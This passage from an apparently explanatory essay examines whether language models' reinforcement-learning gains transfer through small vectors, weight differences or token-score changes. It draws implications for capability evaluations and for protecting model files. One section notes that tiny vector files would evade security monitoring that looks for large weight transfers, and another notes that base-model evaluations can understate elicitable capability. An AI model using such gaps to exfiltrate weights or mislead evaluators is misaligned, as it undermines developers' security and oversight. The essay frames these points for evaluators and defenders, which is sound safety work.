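Subtracting v from the smaller model cut its score to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as strong evidence that v contains reasoning ability. But Altaf's test with random noise showed that a model is easy to damage, so a random change as large as v would have been a useful control.

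What v contains is also unclear. The paper describes the GRPO model in one place as a separately trained counterpart of the supervised model, and in another as a model that received further training. If the two models trained separately from the same start, then

v = ΔW_GRPO − ΔW_SFT

and adding v also subtracts the effect of supervised fine-tuning. Supervised changes are often larger than those from reinforcement learning, so much of v could consist of that subtraction.

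For the transfer to work, the models must have the same architecture and vocabulary, and they should preferably come from the same pre-trained model. Zbeeb and colleagues explain the last condition with linear mode connectivity, the observation that models fine-tuned from a common start often perform well at every point on the straight line between their weights. This makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee success, because the line runs between the two donor models, and adding v to the target's weights gives a different point that may be far from that line.

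A weight difference can also be much smaller than the model. In *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, Zhilong Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the part of each RL update that lies within the base model's own main directions. The most compact version stored about 0.58% as many numbers as the model has parameters and preserved over 99% of the post-training performance. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the file is about 93 MB. Removing the rest of the update also made it easier to combine models trained for different subjects, and the combined models outperformed the best single-subject ones.

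### Carrying over changes in output probabilities

Adding vectors or weights requires models of the same shape. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, avoided this restriction by transferring changes in the token scores. At each step, three models read the same text: a large base model M, a small base model S and the small model's RL-tuned version. The software then computes

scores = M_base + λ(S_RL − S_base)

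and converts the result into probabilities. The factor λ sets the strength, and the main experiments used 1.

Suppose the large model gives "so" a score of 3 and "instead" a score of 2. If those are the only options, "instead" has a 27% probability. If reinforcement learning raised the small model's score for "instead" by 2 and left its score for "so" unchanged, adding those changes to the large model's scores gives 3 for "so" and 4 for "instead", which raises the probability of "instead" to 73%. Because the method adds score changes word by word, the two models must share a vocabulary, but they can differ in width and number of layers.

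The table gives results for Qwen2.5 models. The last column is the average of six mathematics tests, including the three shown.

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base | 68.6% | 3.3% | 93.1% | 45.3% |
| 32B base with changes from the 14B pair | 80.7% | 18.3% | 95.3% | 56.2% |
| RL-tuned 32B | 81.3% | 27.6% | 95.7% | 58.8% |
| RL-tuned 14B alone | 78.2% | 14.4% | 94.6% | 53.5% |

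Ouyang and colleagues report a mean recovered share of 84.8% across the six tests. The share was 95.3% on MATH-500 but only 61.7% on the much harder AIME.

A deployer should compare the method with running the small RL-tuned model alone. The 14B model scores only 2.7 points lower on average than the combined system, which runs 60 billion parameters for every token (32 + 14 + 14), more than four times as many as the 14B model and nearly twice as many as an RL-tuned 32B model. The method mainly saves resources during training. The team estimates that it cuts GPU memory requirements by up to half, because no one has to train the large model.

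The difference in size between the models also matters. Changes from a 7B pair recovered an average of 83.9% of the gain for a 14B model but 63.4% for a 32B model. Recovery was higher when reinforcement learning had changed the token scores of the small and large models in similar directions.

Such a gain is not portable in the strong sense defined here, because a trained model still has to run. But the large model doesn't need its own reinforcement learning.

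### What evaluators should test

Evaluators who check a model for dangerous abilities want to know the most that someone with its weights could get it to do. Drawing out a model's best performance, through prompts, repeated sampling or extra training, is called elicitation. If RL gains can be moved to a base model as activations, an evaluation that only asks the base model questions will understate what someone with the weights can get from it.

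A base model can score much higher with these additions than it does alone. Sinii and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 by almost 29 points using only constant vectors. Ouyang and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on GSM8K from 56.1% to 82.2% using changes from an 8B pair. The 8B model's training included GSM8K problems, and the changes helped much less on competition problems, raising AIME accuracy only from 0% to 2.8%. Still, an evaluator who had tested only the 70B base model would have underestimated the GSM8K score it could reach with those changes by 26 points.

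These results show that a base model's mathematics score can depend heavily on how hard the evaluator tries, but they don't measure dangerous abilities.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also train them, and many people can afford to train a LoRA. An evaluation of a model with downloadable weights should therefore include some fine-tuning, whether or not a constant vector would be enough. Portability would still make the gain easier to get, because a holder could use a tiny file that someone else has made, without any training.

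If a gain can't be moved to the base model as activations, evaluators can infer little about the RL-tuned model from a low score on the base model, even when they steer the base model. They have to test the trained weights directly and repeat the test for each adapter.

### Protecting a small file

A developer who keeps a model private has to protect small files as well as the full set of weights. The vectors for Llama-3.1-8B take up only 262 kilobytes, so they would fit in an email attachment, as would a small LoRA. Security measures that look for unusually large transfers could catch someone copying 16 GB of weights but would probably miss the vectors.

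If the base model is public, anyone with the small file can reproduce the whole gain, so a developer who wants to keep the gain private has to guard the file as carefully as full weights. If the base model is private, a thief needs that model as well as the file. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports poor transfer between related models, which suggests that vectors made for a private model would be of limited use in a public one, even where the dimensions match.

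If a gain can't be moved to a base model as activations, protecting it requires protecting the trained weights. These weights may also exist in a compact form, such as an adapter or the 0.58% core found by spectral rewiring, so the gain could still be small enough to steal.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can also pass on much of a model's ability without its weights or activations. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how unwanted traits reach Google's Gemini models through supervised fine-tuning on text from a teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed a trait, while deleting the prompts did not. They conclude that once a teacher has a behavior, for instance from reinforcement learning, it passes to the student fairly easily and is hard to filter out.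 A developer who guards the weights but sells unlimited access to the model's answers therefore protects only part of the gain.

### The objection from model size

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models, so it may not apply to the largest ones. Constant vectors matched full reinforcement learning in language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the hybrids with gated vectors were tested only up to 32 billion. Loos and Eberle caution that their cache experiments cover only narrow tasks and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The constant-vector experiments also used modest training runs, whose gains on the AIME were far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

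The results show no clear trend with model size. Constant vectors did as well at 14 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion, but gated vectors recovered a smaller share of the gain in the two largest RL-trained pairs than in the two smallest. A long training run on a large model could build abilities that the base model doesn't have, and a constant vector would then probably recover less of the gain.

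This uncertainty matters more to evaluators than to deployers. A deployer who wrongly assumes that a gain requires the trained weights only uses some extra storage, so they can wait for evidence. An evaluator who makes the same mistake may approve a base model's release based on a score that others can easily raise by adding activations.

Large developers could reduce the uncertainty because they have both the base and RL-tuned versions of their models. Fitting vectors for a large language model would probably take far less compute than the reinforcement learning itself, and it would show directly how much of the gain a small file of vectors could reproduce.
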